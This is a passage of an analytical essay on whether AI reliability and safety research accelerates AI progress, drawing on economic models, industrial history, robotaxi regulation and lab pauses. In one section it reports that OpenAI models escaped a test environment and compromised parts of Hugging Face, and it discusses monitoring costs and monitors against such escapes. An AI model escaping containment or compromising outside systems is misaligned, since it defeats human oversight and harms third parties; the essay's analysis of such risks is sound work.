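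Headcounts also leave out the effect of money. A handful of people developed RLHF, but ChatGPT, which used it, influenced the budgets of companies that employ hundreds of thousands. The estimate is therefore least reliable for commercially useful reliability research, which may have its main effect through sales rather than through what researchers discover.

### Does outside research just bring the launch forward?

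Some researchers draw the opposite conclusion from the profit motive, that reliability research doesn't need help from people who care about catastrophe. In *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, Critch (2020) scored ten fields by how much a contribution would help prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. Robustness to unfamiliar conditions got 1 out of 10, as did preference learning, the field that includes RLHF. Interpretability and accountability both got 8.

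Commercial incentives do much to explain the low neglect score for robustness. Companies can't launch AI products that fail outside the laboratory, so they will pay for this research whatever anybody else does. Critch predicted that the neglect score for robustness would fall from 5 out of 10 in 2015 to 1 in 2030. He says the scores are subjective, but the prediction seems right for the best-known faults and less so for consistency between runs, which improved little in tests by Rabanser and colleagues despite its obvious value to customers.

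Critch also argued that outside work on robustness hardly affects how reliable products are when they launch. Suppose a company will launch an agent once it makes errors on fewer than 0.9 percent of refunds. It now makes errors on 2 percent, and its engineers halve the rate every six months, so it will be ready in 6.9 months. If a university group publishes a method that cuts errors by a tenth, the rate falls to 1.8 percent and the agent will be ready in six months. It will launch four weeks earlier but be no more reliable when it launches.

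Christiano replied to Critch that companies weigh reliability against other qualities. Suppose a company launches a product when its scores for reliability and speed add up to 100. Each score is now 45 and rises by one point a month, so the company will launch in five months with 50 points for each. If outside research adds four points to reliability, the company can launch in three months, with 52 for reliability and 48 for speed. The product arrives two months earlier, but it is also more reliable than it would have been.

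Critch answered that reliability matters so much in real decisions that he could treat it as the only factor. This is nearly true of sending large payments without a human check, but false of coding assistants, which spread while they still failed often. Since coding has driven much of the industry's recent growth, Christiano's rule is the better general description. In both versions, outside reliability research leads to earlier deployment, and the two differ only on whether the public also gets a safer product.

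### Why a profit-seeking company may spend too little

Critch assumed that companies will fund the reliability their customers need. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) uses game theory to work out when they do. It models one AI provider and several competing firms that use its language model, such as travel agencies with a customer chatbot. The chatbot cuts the agencies' costs, but it sometimes gives bad advice about cancelling a booking, which damages the agency's reputation while the provider loses nothing directly.

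The game has four stages. The provider first decides how much safety training to give its model. Each agency then bargains with the provider over the fee, adds safety training of its own if it wants to, and decides how much to sell. Each agency's cost per sale is:

*cost = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β*

The provider's safety training is *n*, and the agency's own is *k*. More of either reduces accidents, but with diminishing returns. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general training fits each agency's business less well than the agency's own data. The remaining costs, *a*, include those that no amount of safety data can remove, and *b* measures how expensive the avoidable accidents are.

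The provider pays for safety because a safer model is worth more to the agencies, which lets it charge them higher fees. It can also spread the expense, since training the model once helps every agency. But bargaining gives the provider only part of the value it creates. If the agencies pay by subscription and still do some safety training of their own, Tsoy's formulas imply that:

*provider's spending / spending that would maximise the industry's profit = φ^(1/(1 − ρ))*

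Here φ is the provider's bargaining power, from 0 to 1. If φ and ρ are both 0.5, the provider does a quarter as much safety training as would be best for the industry. All the agencies would gain if they jointly paid for more training, but they negotiate separately, and each would rather let the others pay.

The agencies, by contrast, tend to spend more than is best for the industry. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take customers from its rivals, so it gains more than the industry does. The provider invests less when it charges by the amount of text, as Anthropic mostly does, than when it sells subscriptions, because charging for text discourages use.

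The chatbots aren't always less safe when the provider underspends. Suppose each agency wants 100 units of effective safety training. If the provider supplies 30, the agency adds 70, and if the provider supplies 50, the agency adds 50. Safety is the same in both cases, but several agencies have paid separately for training the provider could have done once. The finished chatbot becomes safer only if the provider supplies more than 100 units.

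The same would presumably happen if a university gave the provider a free method worth 20 units. The agencies would cut their own spending and customers would see no difference in safety, which is close to what Critch predicted for robustness. The agencies' profits would rise, and more firms might find the chatbot worth using. But an underpaid provider may be slow to develop a method, so outside research could speed up its arrival by more than Critch's argument suggests. Even in a profitable industry, useful reliability research can go undone for years if no single company can charge enough for it.

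Tsoy's results depend on strong assumptions. There is only one provider, so no rival can win customers with a safer chatbot. The agencies are all alike, and the chatbot is never good enough to let one of them drive out the others. Extra safety training never makes the chatbot less useful. The analysis also leaves out the next generation of AI, so it can explain who pays for reliability but not how that affects the pace of progress.

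Tsoy also excludes catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. In his model, the provider earns money from safety because accidents cost its customers money. A travel agency loses nothing if the same language model helps a stranger design a weapon, so it has no reason to pay more for a model that refuses. Without a law or a threat to its own reputation, the provider would have little commercial reason to prevent such misuse. Companies are therefore much less likely to work on preventing it of their own accord than to fix a chatbot's advice on cancellations, and this work would bring in less customer money to speed up the next model.

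## What happened in other industries?

In other industries, a firm's research has usually helped other firms more than the firm that paid for it, and safety inventions have often let people do more of something dangerous. Both patterns make it more likely that reliability research speeds up AI. But publicised accidents have reduced the use of a technology for years, and lawsuits have delayed new products even while firms kept inventing.

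### How economists measure spillovers

If an AI company finds a way to stop its agent from paying wrong refunds, a rival may improve its own agent by learning the method, lose customers to that company, or both. Economists call the rival's benefit a spillover if the rival did not pay for the research. They have to measure it separately from the lost sales, because the two affect the rival's profits in opposite directions.

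Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen (2013), in *Identifying technology spillovers and product market rivalry*, did this by calculating how close each pair of firms was in technology and, separately, in the markets where they sold. The technology measure, which the economist Adam Jaffe introduced in 1986, uses the share of each firm's patents in every technology class:

*closeness = sum of (A's share × B's share) / √(sum of A's squared shares × sum of B's squared shares)*

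Each sum runs over all the classes. Closeness is 1 for two firms with the same mix of patents and 0 for two firms with no classes in common.

Suppose firms A and B each have half of their patents in language processing, with A's other half in chip design and B's in medical imaging. They overlap only in language processing, so the top of the fraction is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Each firm's squared shares add up to 0.5, so the bottom is 0.5, and their closeness is 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.5. If B has built up $10 billion of research, $5 billion of it counts towards the pool of knowledge that A can draw on.

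Closeness in products is measured with the same formula, using shares of sales in place of shares of patents. If A sells only chatbots and B sells only scanners, B's research takes no customers from A. If both sold only chatbots, all $10 billion would count as research by a competitor. The two effects can be estimated separately because some pairs of firms share technology but not customers, and others share customers but not technology.

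Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019), in *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, repeated the analysis with 1,985 American firms and data up to 2015. The 2013 study had covered 705 firms up to 2001. The table converts their main estimates into the effect of a 10 percent increase in other firms' accumulated research:

| Effect on a firm | Research by firms with similar technology | Research by firms with similar products |
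|---|---|---|
| Market value | +3.1% | −0.8% |
| Patents, weighted by citations | +2.7% | −0.7% |
| Sales from the same staff, equipment and research | +2.3% | About zero |
| Its own research spending, relative to sales | +1.2% | +0.5% |

Firms in the same field may all do more research because demand has surged, which would look like a spillover. To rule this out, the researchers used changes in state and federal tax credits that made research cheaper for some firms than for others. With this method, the estimated effect of shared technology on productivity remained, but its estimated effect on market value was about two thirds smaller.

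This difference matters for AI companies because their main rivals use similar technology and sell similar products. Under the tax-credit estimates, if both groups of firms did 10 percent more research, a company's productivity would rise by about 2.7 percent, but its market value would rise by only 0.2 percent because competition would take away nearly all the profit from the shared knowledge.

Lucking and colleagues also estimated how much an extra dollar of research adds to output each year:

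*private return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.043) = 13.6%*

*social return = 2.345 × (0.015 + 0.231) = 57.7%*

The 2.345 is the typical firm's ratio of sales to accumulated research. The 0.015 represents the firm's own productivity gain, the 0.043 represents sales taken from competitors, and the 0.231 represents the gain to other firms that learn from the research. About three quarters of the private return therefore comes from sales taken from competitors, and over nine tenths of the social return goes to other firms. The 2013 study found a similar social return (55.0 percent) and a higher private return (20.7 percent).

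These returns are calculated as if all firms were the same size and equally connected, and other methods give very different figures. Innovation Growth Lab's *Measuring the Social Returns of R&D Investment* (2026) reports estimates of £5 to £20 of social value for each £1 of research. An earlier survey, Hall, Mairesse and Mohnen's *Measuring the returns to R&D* (2009), concluded that social returns exceed private ones but are often measured imprecisely. The evidence that social returns are higher is therefore much stronger than the evidence for any estimate of how much higher.

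The last row of the table shows that firms spend more on research when their competitors do more of it. This response was absent before the mid-1990s and has grown since. In the most recent years, a 10 percent increase in competitors' research was associated with a rise of about 0.8 percent in a firm's own research relative to its sales. The effect is small, but it means an AI company's reliability research could speed up the field by prompting rivals to do more research of their own, even if they learned nothing from it.

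### What carries over to AI

Knowledge spreads between AI companies in several ways. Published papers describe methods, and researchers who change employers take unpublished knowledge with them. When a developer releases open weights (the trained parameters of a model), anyone can study the model and train it further. A company can also train its model on the answers of a rival's model, which copies some of that model's behaviour without revealing how the rival produced it.

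Training a model on another model's answers copies some kinds of reliability better than others. A model that follows refund policies carefully shows this in its answers, so a competitor can train its own model to imitate it. A probe that reads a model's internal activity doesn't show in the answers, so the competitor would have to read about it or build its own. A model trained to imitate another model's "I don't know" learns where that model lacks knowledge, but its own gaps may be elsewhere.

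The four-to-one ratio of social to private returns probably does not apply to frontier AI. The firms in the sample were mostly manufacturers, and the method relies on patents, which are a poor guide to AI companies that keep their training methods secret. A rival may also lack the spare chips to use what it learns. Most importantly, a social return measures extra output rather than faster invention. If a hundred retailers save money by using better AI agents to handle refunds, output rises, but the next model may not arrive any sooner.

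Bloom and colleagues found that smaller firms generate lower social returns because they tend to work in technological niches. This fits the idea that general techniques advance frontier AI more than narrow datasets do.

A more direct test could be to sort AI papers into safety and capability work and count how often capability papers cite safety papers, adjusting for the number of each. The count would miss methods that companies never publish, and some citations are only courtesies. But if capability papers cited a few safety papers heavily and ignored many others, that would support the view that a few ideas, such as RLHF, account for most of safety research's side effects on capabilities.

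### Safety inventions that widened use

The miner's safety lamp is a well-documented example of a safety device that extended a dangerous activity. Coal miners in the early nineteenth century worked by candles and open lamps, which could ignite the methane that leaked from the coal. In 1815, the chemist Humphry Davy enclosed a lamp's flame in fine metal gauze. The gauze absorbed heat, so burning gas inside the lamp did not ignite the gas outside.

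Mining deaths rose after the safety lamp came into use. A parliamentary committee on mining accidents reported in 1835 that 447 people had died in the mines of Durham and Northumberland in the 18 years before the lamp, and 538 in the 18 years after. The committee attributed the rise to the mines producing far more coal, some of it from seams that had been too gassy to work before. The historian Michael Flinn estimated that the region's output grew 28 percent, from about 5.4 million tons in 1815 to 6.9 million in 1830. Deaths rose by 20 percent, so deaths per ton probably changed little.

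The lamp was not the only cause. Demand for coal was growing anyway, the lamp could fail in a strong draught, and records of deaths were incomplete. But mine owners used the lamp to reach coal they could not otherwise have sold, as well as to make existing work safer.

The railway air brake had a similar effect. On early American railways, brakemen stopped a train by running along the roofs of the moving cars and turning a brake wheel on each one. In 1869 George Westinghouse patented a compressed-air brake that the driver could apply to every car. He soon redesigned it so that a loss of pressure applied the brakes. This was an early case of bounded harm, because a hose could still burst, but the failure would stop the train instead of leaving it without brakes.

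Better brakes allowed railways to run longer, heavier and faster trains. Passenger lines adopted the brakes fairly quickly. Freight lines were slower, partly because they exchanged cars, and a train needed compatible brakes on many of its cars. Congress made air brakes compulsory in 1893. The same law required automatic couplers, so that workers no longer had to stand between cars, which makes it hard to say how many lives the brakes alone saved.

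The elevator is the most familiar example but has the weakest evidence. Factories already used hoists to lift goods, where a broken rope might destroy only the load. In 1854, Elisha Otis stood on a raised platform in New York and had the rope cut. A spring forced catches into the guide rails and stopped the fall. Three years later, his company installed a passenger elevator in a New York store. AI adoption has followed a similar sequence, starting where failures do little harm. But tall buildings also needed steel frames and better motors, and nobody can say how long the elevator would have taken to spread without Otis's brake.

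All three inventions complemented another capability, as in Kremer's O-ring model. A powerful locomotive is worth more with good brakes, and a deep mine is worth more with a lamp that won't start a fire. People remember these cases because they succeeded, so we can't infer from them how often a safety device widens use.

### Accidents that changed what firms invented

Medical devices provide better evidence because researchers can compare products affected by an accident or lawsuit with similar products that were not. In October 2009, a Los Angeles hospital disclosed that it had given 206 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during CT brain scans. The hospital had changed the scanner's settings. The New York Times ran more than 20 articles about medical radiation over the next two years.

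*Risk-Mitigating Technologies* (Galasso and Luo, 2019) measured manufacturers' response by comparing patents on radiation safety, such as shielding and dose control, with other patents on radiation scanners. From 2010, there were about 110 percent more safety patents than there would have been if they had followed the same trend as the others. The increase was between 36 and 87 percent when the comparison used less closely related devices. Manufacturers also applied to sell about 30 percent more new radiation devices than expected, and products that advertised dose control accounted for the rise.

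Some of the new safety features were simple, such as an alert when the dose exceeded a set limit. Others changed how scanners worked. Manufacturers returned to a technique from the 1970s called iterative reconstruction, which starts with a guess at the image and improves it step by step. They had shelved it because it took 45 minutes per image slice, compared with 30 seconds for the usual method, but it could cut the dose by up to 90 percent. Even with modern computers, it was slower at first and sometimes gave poorer images, and by one estimate radiologists needed about 90 days to get used to the new images. The industry accepted something like an alignment tax because its customers had become willing to pay for safety.

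Hospitals and clinics became about 25 percent more likely to replace or upgrade a CT scanner than a chest X-ray machine, but the number of high-radiation scans for older Americans fell by about 20 percent relative to other scans and had not recovered by 2017. If AI followed this pattern, a notorious failure would increase spending on reliability research but reduce AI use, so the effect through revenue could be negative for several years.

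Galasso and Luo also explain that fear of a product makes safer designs more profitable and riskier ones less so. Total invention is likely to rise if existing products are much less safe than science allows, because firms have many safer designs to pursue. If products are already about as safe as they can be, firms mostly abandon risky projects and total invention falls. AI agents still behave inconsistently from one run to the next, which suggests they have plenty of room to improve.

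Fear of lawsuits can instead reduce invention, as Galasso and Luo (2019) show for medical implants in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* A maker of jaw implants went bankrupt in 1990, and its patients sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants. Because implants were a tiny part of their business, many large polymer suppliers stopped selling to implant makers of any kind. Galasso and Luo found that patenting of implants fell by 36 percent relative to other medical devices, excluding jaw and breast implants, which were both the subject of lawsuits. The suppliers' own patenting of polymers did not fall noticeably.

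Congress exempted suppliers from most of this liability in 1998, and implant patenting recovered gradually after four or five years. Galasso and Luo estimated that the lost devices cost at least $4.1 billion a year, but they did not weigh this against the injuries that might have been prevented by having fewer devices.

They suggest that the same could happen in AI and robotics. An AI company that supplies a general model to thousands of businesses is more like DuPont than like the implant maker. In Tsoy's model, the provider loses nothing directly when a customer's chatbot gives bad advice. If courts made providers pay for such mistakes, a provider might improve its model, but it might also refuse to serve riskier customers, such as hospitals and law firms. Refusing them would reduce the use of AI in those fields without much affecting research on the next general model.

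When injured patients sue the maker of a device directly, the damage to innovation is narrower. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2024) followed 45 leading device firms from 1995 to 2020. While a firm was defending a large group of lawsuits over one kind of device, it was about 40 percent less likely to apply to sell a new device of that kind. Such lawsuits lasted seven years on average. Other firms selling the same kind of device also introduced fewer new ones, but introductions did not decline in neighbouring categories, and they recovered in the affected category soon after the lawsuits ended.

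The firms did not slow their patenting during those years, and the devices they introduced during and after the lawsuits were safer. The lawsuits therefore mainly delayed releases, with little sign that they reduced research. An AI company might likewise keep training better models while its lawyers held back a product. But the comparison is imperfect, because a device patent doesn't help its owner invent the next device the way an unreleased AI model can help build its successor.

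Older studies also cast doubt on the claim that liability generally slows innovation. Galasso and Luo cite Viscusi and Moore, who found that American manufacturers with higher liability insurance costs in the 1980s spent more on research. Galasso and Luo's own earlier work found that medical device patenting fell when states reduced doctors' liability. So legal risk tends to push firms towards safer products when they can still sell them, but it tends to stop invention when an essential supplier can leave the market.

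### Do people take more risk when they feel protected?

Sam Peltzman, an economist at the University of Chicago, made the best-known argument that protection changes behaviour. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), he examined the safety features, such as seat belts, that American law had required in new cars since the 1960s. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20 percent higher without them. Peltzman found that the rules had not reduced deaths. His data over time suggested that the rules had saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents, as one would expect if protected drivers drove less carefully. His comparison between states did not show the same pattern.

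Later research mostly supports a weaker version of the claim. Cohen and Einav (2003) studied how many people wore seat belts in each American state and found that greater use reduced deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence that belts led to careless driving.

A trial with taxis in Munich gave results closer to Peltzman's view. Some of the cars in a fleet had anti-lock brakes, which prevent the wheels from locking when a driver brakes hard, but the cars were otherwise the same. Over three years, the cars with anti-lock brakes had about as many accidents as the rest. Observers who did not know which cars had these brakes recorded sharper turns and harder braking in the cars that did. The brakes may have changed behaviour more than seat belts did because drivers can feel what anti-lock brakes do every time they stop, while a seat belt makes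 no difference until a crash.

People can respond to protection by taking less care each time or by doing the risky thing more often, and both matter for the total:

*total harm = number of uses × chance of an error × share of errors that nobody catches × damage per error*

Suppose a retailer's AI agent handles 1,000 refunds and gets 2 percent wrong. A clerk catches nine in ten of those errors, so two wrong refunds go out. The AI company then cuts the error rate to 0.5 percent, so the retailer drops the check and gives the agent 10,000 refunds. Now 50 wrong refunds go out. Harmful errors rise 25-fold even though the error rate falls to a quarter of what it was, because the agent handles ten times as many refunds and no clerk checks them.

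This may still be a good decision for the retailer, which saves the clerk's time on every refund and can compensate customers for the errors. As with the safety lamp, the rise in harm does not mean that the invention failed. But we can infer little about total harm from a fall in errors per task unless we also know how people changed their use of the tool. Anti-lock brakes suggest that people will change their use more when they can see the improvement for themselves, as they can with an agent they use every day.

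### Driverless taxis

Driverless taxis show the link between safety and use more directly than chatbots do, because a company needs a regulator's permission to operate them. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, which General Motors owned. The Cruise car ran over her and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that its cars were unsafe and that it had misrepresented safety information. In December 2024, General Motors stopped funding the service after spending over $10 billion on it.

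Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company Alphabet, raised $5.6 billion in October 2024, less than two months before General Motors gave up on Cruise's robotaxis. Waymo's own researchers later reported that over 56.7 million driverless miles, its cars had about 85 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had on the same kinds of road. Investors may have cared as much about Waymo's technology and wealthy parent as about its safety record. General Motors cited competition and the cost of expanding, but Cruise could not compete for passengers in California without a permit.

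Regulators then let Waymo operate in more areas as its business grew. In August 2026, California's utilities commission approved its expansion to the rest of the Bay Area, Sacramento and much of Southern California (Maxwell, 2026, *Waymo Receives Approval to Expand Future Service to Entire Bay Area*). The DMV had approved the same areas the year before. By September, the service had reached 14 cities (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Waymo completed a record 1,528,823 driverless rides in California that month (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). In late October, it added nearly 250 square miles to its coverage in five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

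On 11 November, California's DMV banned Waymo's cars from the state's freeways. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, describes two incidents behind the decision. Three cars drove into a part of Highway 101 closed for construction, and a Waymo was involved in an incident with police vehicles on Highway 280. A widely shared video showed one of the company's cars trying to pass officers who were slowing traffic. Waymo said the construction incidents involved no injuries or collisions. The DMV objected that Waymo's cars kept entering construction zones even after the company had taken corrective action.

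A regulator banned Waymo from some driving because its cars repeatedly ignored lane closures, even though they may have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers. A closed lane is the kind of unusual condition that tests robustness, and the regulator could not predict when the next car would ignore one. Waymo could still carry passengers on city streets, so reliability mattered separately for each kind of driving, much as a retailer might trust an agent with small refunds but not large ones.

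Waymo went further than the DMV required and stopped using freeways in every market. Potter notes in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that this was the second time in 2026 that safety problems had stopped Waymo's freeway rides in California. A fault that appears in one state can exist in every car that runs the same software, so a company may have to stop using that software everywhere at once. The same is true of an AI model that serves thousands of businesses.

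Waymo's growth depends on more than safety. Hubbard reports that nearly half of the miles its cars drive in California carry no passenger, which raises the cost of each ride however well the cars drive. It is also unclear how much fares contribute to research, since Alphabet and other investors can pay for it. Most chatbots and AI agents need no permit, so their makers can release them with faults that would keep a taxi off the road. For Waymo, though, the value of one reliability improvement is unusually easy to see. According to KQED's *'Hazard to Public Safety'*, the freeway ban will last until the company corrects the problems.

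## When does safety work slow AI down, and when is a speed-up worth it?

Safety work slows AI down when it takes chips and staff away from capability research, or when a company halts training until its safeguards are ready. The halts and postponements that AI companies disclosed in 2025 and 2026 mostly lasted weeks. Work that speeds AI up is worth doing only if it removes more danger than it adds by leaving less time to prepare, and many commercial reliability fixes probably don't meet that condition.

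### How long has safety held models back?

The best evidence for the view that safety work slows AI down comes from OpenAI in the summer of 2026. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that the company's models escaped from a test environment in July and compromised parts of Hugging Face. OpenAI then stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it planned to release, while it secured its research systems and extended its monitoring. The company said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that the security work had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

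A second slowdown overlapped with the first. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra, its next model, had "critical" abilities in cyberattacks. It paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. It also held back its largest reinforcement learning run, which it restarted on 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). The company released Astra on 3 September, the date on its *Safety overview* (2026), 27 days after the announcement. Outsiders don't know when OpenAI would otherwise have released the model, so the delay may have been shorter or longer than 27 days.

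Companies have held back other models too:

- In July 2025, OpenAI postponed an open-weight model about a week before its planned launch and gave no new date. Sam Altman, the chief executive, said the team needed more time to test "high-risk areas", as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI delays release of open-weight model indefinitely over safety concerns* (2025).
- In June 2026, OpenAI postponed GPT-5.6 while American officials reviewed its cybersecurity risks. It rescheduled the launch for 9 July, some weeks later, according to Holmberg (2026), in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*.
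- Anthropic restricted the first release of Mythos, a model unusually strong at cybersecurity, and brought out a safer version in June 2026. OpenAI similarly limited early access to Astra's most advanced cybersecurity abilities, a resemblance that Semafor noted.

A company that postpones a release loses sales, but its researchers can keep using the model to build the next one. Some people doubt that withholding a finished model makes the public safer. *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, partly because delay can leave a powerful technology in very few hands.

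A training halt affects research more directly, though it can delay the frontier by less than its own length. Suppose a lab stops all capability research for the first two weeks of Gan's 18-month scenario, while its stock of chips keeps doubling every six months. With a research elasticity of 0.5, it finishes after:

*12 × log₂(2^(18/12) + 2^(0.5/12) − 1) = 18.18 months*

The two-week halt delays the end by about five days because it comes when the lab has the fewest chips. The same halt just before the end would delay it by the full two weeks.

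Monitoring uses compute for as long as it runs. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds roughly 20 percent to the inference compute it monitors. If a lab had to monitor all its capability research at that rate without getting more chips, 83 percent of its research compute would be left for research, and the 18-month period would take about 19 months. This probably overstates the delay, because pretraining and other work use a lot of compute that isn't inference.

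Better safety work might have prevented part of the slowdown. Based on tests it ran afterwards, OpenAI believes the safeguards already in its products would have stopped the Hugging Face incident. If it had also applied them to its research systems, it might have avoided the two-week halt.

The effect of safety research also depends on whether a company would hold back a release until it had adequate safeguards. OpenAI's own rules required this for Astra, so quicker ways of building safeguards would have brought the release forward. A company without such rules might have released the model at once, so building safeguards would only have delayed it. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means giving labs "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, not imposing a fixed delay. On that definition, faster safety research shortens the wait.

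A pause may even save some research time by keeping researchers from leaving. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that OpenAI would have lost more researchers without one. His claim is hard to check, but the company had recently lost several senior safety staff.

### Who gives up the chips?

People who think safety research slows AI down usually assume that it takes chips from capability research, but the chips can come from serving customers instead. Gan compares these options for the lab in the 18-month scenario, using the 75 percent chance of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the main comparison, customers may lose up to 11.5 percent of the services they would have received during the 18 months.

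| Who gives up chips for safety | Capability research | Safety research | Customers | Delay | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 50% | 5% | 45% | None | 75% |
| Customers | 50% | 14.8% | 35.2% | None | 57.7% |
| Capability research | 40.7% | 14.3% | 45% | 1.2 months | 54.8% |

If the chips for extra safety work are taken from serving customers, new capabilities still arrive on schedule. If they are taken from capability research, new capabilities arrive later and safety researchers have more time to prepare, so each percentage point of extra safety compute removes 25 percent more danger than it would if the chips came from serving customers. But customers also wait longer for better models.

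The last row of the table stays within the limit on lost services only if customers can't use the chips that capability research frees up at the end of the period. If they could use those chips immediately, a delay would make them lose much more service, and the lab should take chips from customers instead. The better choice changes when customers can use about 63.5 percent of all chips at the end of the period.

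Safety research may also advance capability. In one version of Gan's model, a chip used for safety research contributes a fifth as much to capability as one used for capability research. If χ is this fraction, and *f* is the fraction of the extra safety compute that comes from capability research, then:

*change in effective research compute = extra safety compute × (χ − f)*

Safety work speeds the lab up if χ is larger than *f* and slows it down if χ is smaller. Suppose χ is 0.2 and safety work takes 9.5 percentage points of compute from customers. The lab gains the equivalent of 1.9 points of capability research and finishes about six days early. If the compute comes from capability research instead, each point delays the finish by 0.09 months, compared with 0.11 months when safety work has no side effect.

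Those six days cancel little of the safety gained. With a safety share of 14.5 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 58.7 percent with the side effect and 58.1 percent without it. The side effect also gives customers better models sooner, so the lab can take more chips away from serving them within the same limit on lost services. If the lab knew this beforehand and used those extra chips for safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 53.2 percent.

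Reliability research that helps models finish long tasks may have a χ well above 0.2, while work on refusals may have a χ near or below zero. One safety project can therefore speed a company up while another slows it down, even if both use the same number of chips.

Gan's estimates of danger depend on how much safety researchers learn from extra compute. If they learn a quarter as much as Gan assumes, raising the safety share to 14.5 percent lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 97.9 to 96.8 percent. The model also leaves out revenue. A lab that cut its service to customers by a fifth might earn less and buy fewer chips later, so moving compute from customers to safety work could still slow the lab down.

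### What rivals do with more money

The lab in Gan's model has no rivals that react to it. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models several firms racing to build AGI. Each firm divides its resources between speed, which improves its chance of arriving first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster. Safety always slows a firm in this model because it takes resources away from speed. The model therefore leaves out reliability research that makes an AI system both safer and more capable.

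When more firms share a fixed pool of resources, they put more of it into speed. They may even race when they expect AGI to do them more harm than good. Suppose AGI has a 40 percent chance of earning the winner $100 billion and a 60 percent chance of causing a disaster that costs every firm $100 billion. A firm that builds it with no rivals loses $20 billion on average. But if a rival will build it anyway, a firm that stays out loses $60 billion on average, while one that races with a 50 percent chance of winning loses $40 billion.

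In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. When few firms are racing, more money can lower the risk because they spend some of it on safety. Once there are so many firms that building AGI has a negative expected value, more money raises the risk. Revenue from reliable products could therefore speed up AI in both cases but make it safer only when few firms are racing.

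Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask a similar question about the price of compute. Their competitors also divide compute between safety and performance, but a system can become harder to make safe as its performance improves:

*performance = B × (performance compute)^β*

*safety = A × (safety compute)^α / performance^θ*

Here α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with compute, and θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. *A* and *B* are constants. Safety is expressed as the odds of avoiding disaster, so a value of 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding it.

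If a developer doubles both kinds of compute, safety is multiplied by 2^(α − θβ). For example, if α and β are both 0.5 and the developer starts with an 80 percent chance of avoiding disaster, doubling all compute raises that chance to 82.6 percent when θ is 0.5 but lowers it to 77.1 percent when θ is 1.5. When competitors are identical, cheaper compute improves safety only if α is greater than θβ.

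The value of θ probably differs between kinds of harm. Jensen and colleagues suggest that it may be small or negative for driverless cars, because people are unlikely to buy a car that performs well but isn't safe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) similarly predicts that competition will produce considerable investment in preventing many kinds of accident, but argues that frontier AI companies neglect research on possible catastrophes. More money might therefore make a refund agent safer while making the most powerful models more dangerous.

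One company's success can also change how safe the race is. Jensen and colleagues find that a small subsidy to one competitor may reduce safety, but a large enough one improves it because the others can no longer keep up, so the leader can spend less on performance and more on safety. By analogy, reliability revenue that gives a company a slight lead might make the race more dangerous, while an overwhelming lead could make it safer if the leader used its advantage to be careful.

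### Does the speed-up cancel the safety gained?

Suppose some safety work removes a share *g* of the total danger, *H*, but also brings powerful AI forward by *d* months. If each lost month of preparation adds *V* to the danger, the work makes people safer on balance when:

*g × H > V × d*

In words, the added safety must remove more danger than the lost preparation time adds.

Gan's model of racing labs gives values for *H* and *V*. It measures danger by cumulative hazard, *H*, which is the sum of the monthly danger over 18 months. The chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*), so a 75 percent chance corresponds to an *H* of 1.386. At the full-speed pace, each extra month before the end lowers *H* by 0.083, even after counting the additional time people live with dangerous models.

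Dividing 0.083 by 1.386 gives 6 percent, so work that brings AI forward by a month has to remove more than 6 percent of the danger to be worth it. Someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 25 percent would reach the same figure if the value of preparation time shrank in proportion.

In the earlier revenue example, a reliability improvement that added 20 percent to a company's sales saved about 16 days, or 0.53 months. To compensate, it would have to remove 3.2 percent of the danger:

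| Share of danger removed | Chance of catastrophe after a 16-day speed-up |
|---|---|
| 0% | 76.1% |
| 3.2% | 75% |
| 10% | 72.5% |

A fix for wrong refunds would remove almost none of this danger, so it would fail the test even though it would save retailers money. A monitor that stops agents from escaping a test environment might pass easily, even if it also attracted customers. Nobody has measured how much of the danger either would remove, and both would remove less if people responded by taking more risks.

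*V* is especially uncertain. Gan assumes safety research is productive enough that a 12-month pause at the start would lower the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 40 percent. If researchers learned nothing during the extra months, slower progress would only expose people to dangerous models for longer. *V* would then be negative, and a speed-up would reduce the danger. So the case against accelerating AI depends on people using the extra time well.

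The value of extra time also depends on when it comes. In Gan's scenario, labs cover the second half of the distance to the most capable AI in about the last three months, and three quarters of the danger falls in that period. If researchers can use the strongest models to study safety, an extra month at that stage could be worth much more than one several years earlier.

### Should researchers accept side effects?

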